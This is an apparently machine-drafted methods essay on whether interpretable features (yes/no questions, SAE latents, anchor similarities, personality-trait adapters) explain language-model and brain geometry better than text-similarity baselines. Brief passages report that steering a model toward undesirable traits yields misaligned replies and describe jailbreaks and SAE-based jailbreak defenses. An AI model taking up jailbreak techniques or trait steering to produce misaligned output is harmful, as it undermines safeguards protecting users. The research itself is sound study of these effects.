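Critics of text baselines can fairly say that an opaque vector is no explanation. But interpretable features that predict no better may only be new names for similarity. A list of $m$ feature scores $s$ with weights $\beta$ gives the same prediction after any rotation $Q$:

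$$\beta \cdot s = (Q\beta)\cdot(Qs).$$

The ridge penalty stays the same too, because rotation doesn't change the length of $\beta$. Thirty-five uninterpretable mixtures of the 35 questions therefore predict exactly as well as the questions themselves. An April 2026 entry in *Open reviews* (2026) raises this point about question-based models of the brain, noting that questions convenient for the experimenter are not necessarily the brain's own dimensions.

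A researcher who says that features explain a geometry may mean that the features predict more of it than text does, that they predict as much with far fewer variables, or that they identify the property that moves a concept within it. The added R² tests only the first claim. Testing the second requires plotting the score against the number of variables, and testing the third requires changing the property.

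### Predicting as much with fewer variables

Question-answer embeddings are the best-known example of predicting brain responses well with few interpretable features. Benara and colleagues (2024) cut their list to 29 questions and reached a mean correlation of 0.122 for one participant, compared with 0.118 for an older interpretable set of 985 features. In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (2025), Singh, Antonello and colleagues selected 35 questions from 606. Averaged over eight people, these predicted brain responses 12.0% better than vectors from a LLaMA model, whereas the 2024 questions had done slightly worse than LLaMA. With only five training stories (about 75 minutes of recordings), the 35 questions outperformed the best alternative by 43.4%. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses them as its interpretable baseline.

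In the open review, the reviewer accepts that the questions do about as well as LLaMA but doubts whether they do better. Singh and colleagues gave the language models only ten words of context, to match the questions, and reduced each person's roughly 100,000 voxels to 100 components before fitting. The reviewer also understood that the team had selected the questions using the full training set, even for the comparisons with little data. The reviewer thinks these issues are unlikely to overturn the results.

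The comparison also lacks a 35-dimensional version of the LLaMA vectors, which is a more important gap. Models with fewer variables often generalise better from little data, whether or not the variables have readable names. If 35 combinations of LLaMA's dimensions did equally well, the advantage would come from the number of variables rather than their meaning.

The same control works for concept coordinates. For each list length, such as 1, 5, 20 and 50, the researcher selects that many features within each training fold. The researcher also uses the same training coordinates to form an equal number of combinations of the text encoder's dimensions, for example by partial least squares. If five features reach an R² of 0.45 and the encoder needs 60 combinations to match them, the list is a much shorter description even if its added R² is zero. The count measures only the length of the description,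 not the computation needed to produce it, and a large language model may need a lot of computation to answer one question.

An economical explanation does not show that each property it names matters either. To save computation, Benara and colleagues trained a smaller model to answer all 674 questions at once. It disagreed with the original answers in 11.5% of cases, yet the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. They explain that each prediction draws on many questions and passages, so individual errors have little effect. A good total score is therefore weak evidence that any single question matters.

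### Similarity to anchor texts

Some feature lists are themselves a form of text baseline. In *LDIR*, Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) describe a text by its cosine similarities to a few hundred "anchor" texts, so each number refers to a text the reader can inspect. They choose the anchors from about 6.8 million sentences to be as far apart as possible in an encoder's space. The table gives average rank correlations with human judgements of sentence similarity, multiplied by 100.

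| Representation | Variables | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder itself | 1,024 | 85.93 |
| Similarity to anchors | 500 | 82.82 |
| Similarity to anchors | 200 | 81.99 |
| Yes/no questions, improved method | 9,614 | 77.60 |
| Yes/no questions, method of Benara and colleagues | 10,654 | 65.20 |

The anchors keep most of the encoder's score with a fifth of its dimensions. But the test rewards a representation for capturing overall similarity, which is exactly what anchors measure. If all vectors have length 1 and the rows of $A$ are the anchor vectors, the features of a text with vector $e$ are

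$$s = Ae.$$

The similarities to the anchors, $s$, are a linear function of the encoder's vector, so they contain no information that a baseline with the same encoder lacks. If the anchors are the descriptions of the training concepts, $s$ is the same list of similarities that kernel ridge regression uses. The anchors make the baseline easier to inspect, but they don't provide an alternative explanation.

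A high value on an anchor indicates that two texts are similar, but not in what respect. Wang and colleagues rate the interpretability of anchors as medium and that of yes/no questions as high. They tried to make the type of similarity more specific by using four encoders trained for grammar, similarity, sentiment and logical inference. The average score on three of the tests was 61, compared with about 81 for the ordinary anchors. The change of encoders may account for part of the drop, but Wang and colleagues also see a trade-off between interpretability and performance.

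### What SAE labels leave out

SAE latents seem closer to an explanation because their labels name a topic or property. But their labels don't explain where their directions lie. If $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $a_j$ is its activity, the coordinate of the SAE's reconstruction on axis $u_k$ is, apart from a constant,

$$u_k \cdot \hat{x} = \sum_j a_j\,(u_k \cdot d_j).$$

The ideal regression weight for a latent is therefore the position of its direction on the axis. If the latent for "mentions of dogs" has a large weight, the regression has measured this position, but the label doesn't explain why the direction lies there.

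Some interpretability researchers argue that this gap would remain even with a perfect SAE and perfect labels. Suppose someone had every label and a record of which latents are active on each text, but assigned the latents random, nearly perpendicular directions. The new space would have the same latents but lack arrangements such as the circle on which the days of the week lie in order. A table of the cosines between all the original directions would restore these arrangements, but with 65,536 latents it would have more than two billion distinct entries and be as hard to understand as the geometry it describes.

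Text similarity can supply part of the missing explanation. The researcher can encode the labels and test whether their similarity predicts the cosines between held-out directions. This is the usual baseline, applied to latents instead of concepts. If text similarity predicts the cosines, nearby directions tend to have similar meanings, and any geometry it fails to predict needs another explanation.

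Groups of latents may also reveal a simpler variable. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that each latent usually covers only a region of a curved shape, and that the regions partly overlap. For example, a latent labelled as cold weather is active at one end of a temperature curve, and one labelled as extreme heat is active at the other. Goodfire groups latents that tend to be active together, then examines the space they span. A single variable, temperature, could then explain the positions of several directions when their separate labels do not explain them.

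### Changing one property at a time

The most direct test of whether danger moves a concept is to change the danger and keep everything else nearly the same. A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one property, such as a story in which a wolf attacks some hikers and the same story with a wolf that greets them. The researcher fixes the other properties in the text instead of removing them with a regression, which avoids over-control. The test takes four steps.

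1. Write pairs for many animals, and have people rate both versions on all features to check that mainly danger changes.
2. Write control pairs that change another property, such as the time of day, and match them to the danger pairs in text similarity.
3. Compute the activations for each text and measure the shift along the axis, $\Delta y = u_k \cdot (v_1 - v_2)$.
4. Compare the shift with the one that the feature regression predicts and with the shifts in the control pairs.

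Suppose the regression gives danger a weight of 0.8 and the edit raises danger by 1.5 units, predicting a shift of 1.2. A measured shift of 1.1 for danger and 0.1 for time of day would support the explanation. The two versions might have a similarity of 0.98, which puts their text vectors only 0.2 apart when both have length 1. A neighbour baseline would then predict almost no shift. Kernel ridge might predict a large shift if it heavily weights the direction that changed, but this would only mean that the baseline also contains information about danger.

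Encoders often give opposites similar vectors, so high similarity alone is not enough. The ratings and control pairs guard against edits that change more than the similarity suggests. Even a clean result shows only that the axis responds to danger in a passage. Concluding that danger explains wolves' normal position requires a further inference, which is more convincing if the shifts match the regression weight across many animals.

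Neuroscientists have tested verbal explanations by intervention on a larger scale. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) started with an opaque model that predicts each voxel's response from language model vectors. They found the short phrases with the highest predicted responses and had a language model summarise them as an explanation, such as "food preparation". The language model then wrote stories with a paragraph for each explanation. In new scans of the same three people, 41 of 51 voxels responded more strongly to the paragraph written for their explanation than to the other paragraphs. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. An opaque model can thus be a good source of explanations, even though its prediction score doesn't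 confirm any of them.

Tuckute and Fedorenko (2023) also used a model's predictions to choose new sentences that should drive or suppress the brain's language network. This kind of experiment tests the predictor but not a named property, because the chosen sentences can differ in many ways.

The paragraphs about food preparation also differ from the others in topic, so they don't hold overall similarity fixed. A second experiment by Antonello and colleagues came closer to a minimal pair. Three brain regions that respond to places each responded to the paragraphs meant for the other two, so the researchers wrote stories that separated location names from directions, which normally occur together. When the stories included location names but excluded directions, the location names selectively drove one region, the retrosplenial cortex. The researchers also found a selective explanation for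 a second region, but text based on their explanation for the third, spatial positioning and directions, still drove all three.

Singh and colleagues used the same method to check the weights of their 35 questions. For one participant, they measured the response to paragraphs that emphasised each question and correlated it with the question's weights across the cortex. The correlation was positive for 33 questions but averaged only 0.16. In the best-predicted 1% of voxels, it averaged 0.43 and was statistically significant for 8 questions. The weights therefore contain some information about which properties drive a voxel, but for most questions, good prediction was not enough to show this.

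## Reading a claimed gain in four cases

Readers who have only a study's published scores can't run such experiments, but they can work out which conclusions the scores support. The table lists the possible results when features and text predict the same held-out concepts.

| Result | What one can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Features alone score lower than text | The features capture part of the arrangement, but text predicts it better | Whether the features add anything to text or do the job with far fewer variables |
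| Features alone score about the same as text | Readable variables describe the arrangement as well as text similarity does | Whether both contain the same information |
| Features alone score higher than text | The features capture something that this baseline misses | Whether a better encoder or a fuller text would catch up |
| Features and text together score higher than text alone | The features improve prediction beyond this baseline | Whether the gain is new information or residual confounding |

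The last result can occur together with any of the others, since features that explain less than the text baseline on their own may still improve the fit when combined with it. If a study has no text baseline, the features have outperformed only what the researchers compared them with.

### Personality-trait adapters

An adapter is a small set of changes to a language model's weights that alters its behaviour without retraining the whole network. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, the unreviewed project log from August 2026, describes adapters for 100 personality adjectives, such as *warm*, *careful* and *anxious*. The geometry here is the arrangement of the 100 adapters' weight changes rather than of activations, but the comparison with text works the same way.

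The adjectives come from a list that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published in 1992 to measure the Big Five personality factors: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. For each adjective, a larger language model wrote pairs of replies to 214 prompts, one expressing the trait and the other suppressing it. Training pushed the small model towards the first reply and away from the second. Neither reply could name the trait, and all 100 traits shared the same prompts, so differences between traits could not come from differences between prompts.

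The original claim was that the weights recover the structure of human personality. To test it, the researchers computed the similarity of every pair of adapters and applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors behind many correlated variables. They compared each factor with Goldberg's using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sum_i b_i^2}},$$

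where $a_i$ is the loading of trait $i$ on the factor from the adapters and $b_i$ is its loading on Goldberg's factor. By convention, a value above 0.85 means fair similarity and a value above 0.95 means that the factors are equivalent. Each of the Big Five had its own best match among the adapter factors, but the mean congruence was 0.750 and none of the five reached 0.85.

For the text baseline, the researchers encoded the training replies with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, and averaged the vectors for each trait. They first used only the replies that express the trait, then the difference between those replies and the rejected ones. The table gives the average similarity between traits for each version and the correlation of each set of similarities with the set from the adapters.

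| Source of the similarities | Same factor, same pole | Same factor, opposite poles | Different factors | Correlation with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 0.375 | −0.343 | −0.014 | 1 |
| Replies that express the trait | 0.897 | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.429 |
| Those replies minus the rejected ones | 0.544 | −0.247 | 0.111 | 0.826 |

The encoder represents all the replies similarly because they all come from a helpful assistant answering the same prompts. Subtracting the rejected replies removes most of this shared style and leaves the direction in which training pushed the model. The adapters learned from both replies in each pair, so a baseline that uses only one has less information than they did. The researchers had predicted that text would not reproduce the opposition between poles, and they recorded that this was wrong. If they had stopped at 0.429, the weights would have seemed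 to contain a lot of information missing from the text.

They then applied the same factor analysis to the contrasted text, and it recovered the Big Five with a mean congruence of 0.731. Text did better than the adapters on extraversion (0.772 against 0.714) and worse on emotional stability (0.593 against 0.704), while the other three factors differed by less than 0.03. The mean difference of 0.018 has a standard error of about 0.028 if we treat the five factors as independent, so it is not evidence that the weights have an advantage. Adapters for a second model, Qwen3-4B, gave 0.742. These were trained on the same pairs of replies, so the result extends the finding to another network but not to other training text.

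The evidence supports only the claim the researchers settled on, that the adapters encode the structure of their training text, which loosely resembles the Big Five. The adapters may still have personality structure, since they could have learned it from that text.

Two geometries with matching congruence can also differ in other ways. After centring, the similarity tables for adapters and text correlate at 0.911, which leaves about 17% of the variance unexplained. Random initialisation explains very little of this, because training on the same data from three random starting points gave tables that correlate above 0.995. MiniLM's limits may explain part of the rest, and testing a stronger encoder would show how much. To test whether the Big Five explain any of it, a researcher could add each trait's factor and pole to the text predictor.

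The text baseline does not bear on the effects of using the adapters to change the model. The first principal component of the adapters runs from desirable traits such as *careful* to undesirable ones such as *sloppy*. When the researchers moved the model towards the undesirable end by four times the size of a typical adapter, 12.5% of its replies were badly misaligned but still coherent. A control direction of the same size produced none. *Persona Cartography* (2026) also tests personality adapters by their effects on behaviour. In six models, increasing an adapter's strength mostly produced a steady change in its target trait. The paper also recovers four factors from the models' responses (tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution). Encoding the same responses would be a natural baseline for those factors.

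### SAE features and brain responses

The main result of *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* is that semantic SAE latents recover 94% of peak performance in predicting brain responses to language. The researchers used functional MRI recordings of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. They trained SAEs on several layers of the language model GPT-2 XL, used GPT-4 to sort the latents into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related and other types, and had two people check a sample. At layer 24, where prediction was best, 41% of the latents were semantic.

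| Predictor | Mean correlation with brain responses |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.310 |
| All SAE latents | 0.304 |
| Semantic latents | 0.285 |
| Yes/no questions, method of Benara and colleagues | 0.278 |
| Principal components | 0.251 |
| Random latents with the same total variance | 0.213 |
| Random latents, same number | 0.198 |
| Human ratings of single words | 0.194 |
| All non-semantic latents | 0.189 |

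The 94% is 0.285 divided by 0.304. By the same calculation, random latents with matched variance recover 70%, so "94% of peak" sounds more selective than it is. The semantic latents still have a substantial lead, and squaring the correlations first, to approximate the share of variance explained, gives 88% for them and 49% for the random ones.

That lead is hard to reconcile with how the researchers chose the random latents. They needed about 55% of all the latents to match the variance of the semantic ones. Semantic latents hold 52% of the total variance and the rest hold only 48%, so the random selection must have included some semantic latents. If the researchers drew from all types equally, the selection included about 3,700 of the roughly 6,700 semantic latents. They estimate that the full semantic set has only about 1,200 effective dimensions, so many of its latents are redundant and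 half of them should predict nearly as well as the full set. But the random selection scored only slightly higher than the non-semantic latents alone.

Variance matching doesn't replace a text baseline. Random latents test whether the type of latent matters, while a text encoder would test whether an SAE is needed at all, and the study doesn't include one. The closest dense baseline is the raw activations, which score slightly higher than the latents. Since the SAE computes its latents from these activations, the small difference shows that it preserves most of the information relevant to the brain. The yes/no questions are a more independent baseline, and the semantic latents do not clearly outperform them (p = 0.21).

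A fair encoder baseline would use the words each person had heard up to a given moment, with the same adjustment for the delay in the brain's response. The researcher would then measure how much adding the semantic latents improves the baseline's predictions. Until that is measured, the study supports the claim that semantic latents predict most of what GPT-2 XL's activations can predict about these responses, but not that they explain more than text similarity.

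The researchers see their main contribution as a map of where in the brain different kinds of meaning matter. Before looking at the SAE results, they used three earlier research programmes to predict which of five brain regions would respond to each of five kinds of content, such as emotion or location. The predictions correlated at 0.72 with the observed pattern, compared with 0.38 for principal components and 0.31 for the word ratings. Seven pairings of content and region were statistically significant, and six of them were among the ten predicted.

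This result is more convincing than the 94% because the predictions were made in advance, but it also needs a text baseline. One could encode each passage and five short descriptions, such as "places and directions", then use the passage's similarity to each description as a feature. If these five features produced the same map, it would still be evidence about how the brain organises meaning, but the SAE would not be necessary to find it.

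Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, did include a simple baseline, surprisal. This is the average negative log probability that a language model assigns to a sentence's words, and it measures how hard the sentence is to predict. The brain data came from eight people who heard 200 sentences three times each in a high-resolution scanner. For each voxel, one regression selected a few latents (18 on average) from an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and a second combined them with surprisal.

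The latents predicted responses about as well as Gemma's dense activations. Both clearly improved on the surprisal baseline in the language areas of the temporal lobe (p < 0.001), but neither gave a significant improvement in the middle frontal gyrus. Two other datasets, with different people and materials, also had the smallest gain in the middle frontal gyrus and the largest in the anterior temporal lobe. Without the surprisal baseline, a researcher could easily have attributed the frontal responses to the topics the selected latents describe.

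Lepori and colleagues found a similar contrast between groups of voxels chosen by response pattern. Surprisal was sufficient for voxels that respond strongly to difficult sentences, while latents helped for voxels that respond more strongly to concrete or abstract content. This is weaker evidence than the regional result, because earlier work on the same recordings had already interpreted these response patterns in terms of difficulty and concreteness. Lepori and colleagues therefore present it as a validation of their method.

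Even in the temporal lobe, the gain over surprisal isn't entirely about content. One of the two most frequently selected latents is active only on a sentence's first token. The researchers average each latent over all tokens, so this latent's score is higher for sentences with fewer tokens. All the sentences have the same number of words, so the score indirectly measures how many rare words the tokenizer splits. A baseline with word frequency and token count would capture this directly, and a sentence encoder would test the latents that describe content, such as those for places and for emotions.

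The results for the yes/no questions also differ between the two studies. The latents that Lepori and colleagues used outperformed the questions, while the semantic latents from GPT-2 XL only matched them. The studies used different language models, SAEs, stimuli and regression methods, so their results don't provide a single ranking of readable features that a reader could apply to a new dataset.

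### Human and model personality geometry

The third case is the correlation of 0.765 that Geng and colleagues found between the human and model tables of trait relations. Noise in the human ratings hardly limits this figure, since tables from two random halves of the rating sessions correlate at 0.998. But the study has no baseline that measures how similar the traits' names are as text, and even its check for near-synonyms relied on the human ratings.

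A text-similarity baseline would be easy to build. For each scale, such as *cowardly* to *brave*, the researcher encodes both poles and subtracts one vector from the other, just as the model's trait vectors are differences between poles. The cosine similarities between these differences form a third table to compare with the human and model tables. The result could change the interpretation. If the text table correlates at 0.70 with both the human and the model table, the partial correlation between human and model is 0.54. If it correlates at 0.85 with both, the partial correlation is 0.15.

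Two findings suggest that a text baseline will be strong. Geng and colleagues cite Cutler and Condon (2023), who found that language models' representations of trait words have a similarity structure like the human one. In the adapter project, contrasted training text reproduced most of the geometry of 100 traits. A second baseline should encode the model's own responses.

The prompts that produced the activations also depended on the ratings behind the human table. The model played the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated characters on each scale, including Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for *cunning*. Two traits that correlate in the human table will therefore tend to share characters.

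Shared characters alone can make trait vectors similar. Suppose the model gave every character a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, with no information about personality. If a trait's vector is the average of its five high characters minus the average of its five low ones, then two traits that share three high and three low characters have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{(3+3)/25}{10/25} = 0.6.$$

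Traits with opposite sets of characters would get negative similarities, so these meaningless vectors would correlate somewhat with the human table. The researcher can measure this effect by replacing each character's activations with a random vector and recomputing the correlation.

Geng and colleagues repeated the extraction with other prompts, which is a useful check. The table compares 220 scales that worked with all three kinds of prompt.

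| Prompt contains | Correlation with human table |
|---|---|
| Character and trait | 0.775 |
| Character only | 0.707 |
| Trait only | 0.635 |

The trait-only figure is the safest measure of agreement because no human ratings influenced those prompts. It shows that shared characters do not explain the whole result. The character names were still useful, because without them the model often refused to act out harmful traits. Among 54 scales with a morally worse pole, 18 had too few usable trait-only responses for that pole. The 220 scales may therefore under-represent traits such as cruelty, and the correlation over all 385 could be different.

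Geng and colleagues also tested the trait vectors on quotations from 256 characters not used in the extraction. They correlated the activations for each character's lines with all 385 trait vectors to produce a personality profile, then compared it with human ratings of the character. The median correlation between profiles and ratings was 0.328. They argue that word matching cannot explain this result, because the quotations contain almost no trait words. But a text encoder doesn't need matching words to place a threat closer to *cruel* than to *kind*, so it should be tested on the same quotations as a baseline.

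As with the Binder ratings, an average profile could produce part of the agreement. The model may assign similar profiles to all characters, and human ratings probably also favour the same poles for many of them. The researchers' control, which shuffles the trait labels, does not rule this out. A better control would compare each character's predicted profile with another character's ratings. If the correlation stayed near 0.33, the quotations would have provided little information about individual characters.

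The results still show that the model's trait vectors reflect human relations among traits, including relations between traits that aren't near-synonyms. It is unknown whether the vectors reflect more than the similarity of the trait words. Geng and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that the structure of personality impressions is latent in language. That conclusion hardly depends on the unknown, because a successful text baseline would also support it.

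### What descriptions miss about SAE latents

In the fourth case, the text baseline fails to predict something that the network's own geometry predicts fairly well. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) measures how much context an SAE latent depends on. A latent for the name "Robert" needs only one word, while a latent for expressions of uncertainty may need a whole passage.

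They calculate how strongly a small change in each preceding token's input vector $x_t$ would affect the latent's activity $z$ at the current position $T$. Dividing by the total gives each token's share of the influence, and the entropy of these shares is the nonlocality:

$$p(t) = \frac{\|\partial z / \partial x_t\|^2}{\sum_{t' \le T}\|\partial z / \partial x_{t'}\|^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_{t \le T} p(t)\log_2 p(t).$$

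If a single token has all the influence, $H$ is 0. If $n$ tokens share it equally, $H$ is $\log_2 n$, so 3 bits correspond to 8 tokens and 5 bits to 32. The main experiments average $H$ over the 32 passages that activate the latent most strongly, using up to 128 tokens of context.

Lin and colleagues took six latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found each one's nearest neighbours in two ways. One used the cosine similarity of the latents' decoder directions, and the other used the similarity of their written descriptions, measured with the text encoder BGE. The table lists the three nearest neighbours of each kind for five of the six latents.

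| Latent | Its nonlocality (bits) | Neighbours by direction | Neighbours by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Robert" | 0.98 | 1.00–1.81 | 1.00–4.76 |
| Quality, reliability or suitability | 1.50 | 1.40–1.55 | 3.93–4.52 |
| Order of events in time | 3.01 | 2.71–3.54 | 3.86–4.33 |
| Relative clauses | 3.11 | 2.15–4.22 | 4.28–4.59 |
| Conditional language and uncertainty | 5.09 | 3.58–5.41 | 1.44–3.36 |

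The latent for quality and suitability depends on about three tokens. Its neighbours by description concern nearly the same topics, such as quality control and product selection, but depend on the equivalent of 15 to 23 tokens. Its neighbours by direction have less similar descriptions, such as "positive affirmations and expressions of approval", but also depend on about three tokens. Across all five latents, a neighbour by direction differs from the original by 0.5 bits on average, while a neighbour by description differs by 1.9 bits.

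Descriptions miss nonlocality because they cover what a latent responds to, but not how much text the network needs to detect it. Lin and colleagues give the example of two latents that both concern beauty: one may respond to the word itself, and the other to a passage depicting a beautiful scene. An encoder that receives only the two descriptions can't distinguish the latents.

The descriptions do not predict nonlocality well, but this result does not show that text in general lacks the information. Under the equal-information rule, the baseline should also use the passages that activate each latent. A latent for beauty probably depends on little context if it is active on the same word in all 32 passages, and on more context if the passages describe beautiful scenes in different words. A simple measure of how often the activating token repeats might therefore predict nonlocality well.

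Six hand-picked examples are also a small sample from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, and the neighbours by direction aren't always close, since those of the relative-clause latent span more than 2 bits. A stronger test would be to predict the nonlocality of thousands of held-out latents from the average of their neighbours, separately for each kind of neighbour, and report both R² scores. Noise should not be a serious obstacle, since rankings of this layer's latents from two halves of the same data agree well enough that rankings from different text collections could correlate at up to about 0.95.

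Inferring abstractness from nonlocality is less secure. To test this inference, the researchers inserted words that typically activate a latent into unrelated passages. A latent that still activates depends more on the words than on their meaning. In a set of about 100 latents from another model, the correlation between nonlocality and this response ranged from −0.39 to −0.46, depending on the layer and SAE. The researchers also rewrote passages in different words and found a correlation of 0.27 between nonlocality and whether the latents stayed active. Nonlocality is thus related to abstractness, but a latent can need a long context for other reasons.

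The measure can still correct a misleading interpretation. Lin and colleagues examined 25 latents that an earlier method had selected for defending a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past the model's refusals. Of these, 21 had zero nonlocality because they were active almost exclusively on the first token of an undisguised request, although their use as a defense might suggest that they detect harmful intent. Steering the model with these 21 raised the share of attacks it resisted from 51% to 91%, while steering with the other four, which depend on content, resulted in 50%. Steering with a random direction of the same strength as the 21 raised the share to 63%.

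These examples still support the claim that latents with similar directions depend on similar amounts of context, and that similarity between descriptions is a poor predictor of similarity in context dependence. This doesn't yet show that nonlocality explains where the directions lie. To test that, one would check whether the difference in nonlocality between two latents helps predict the cosine between their directions, beyond what the similarity of their descriptions and activating passages already predicts.
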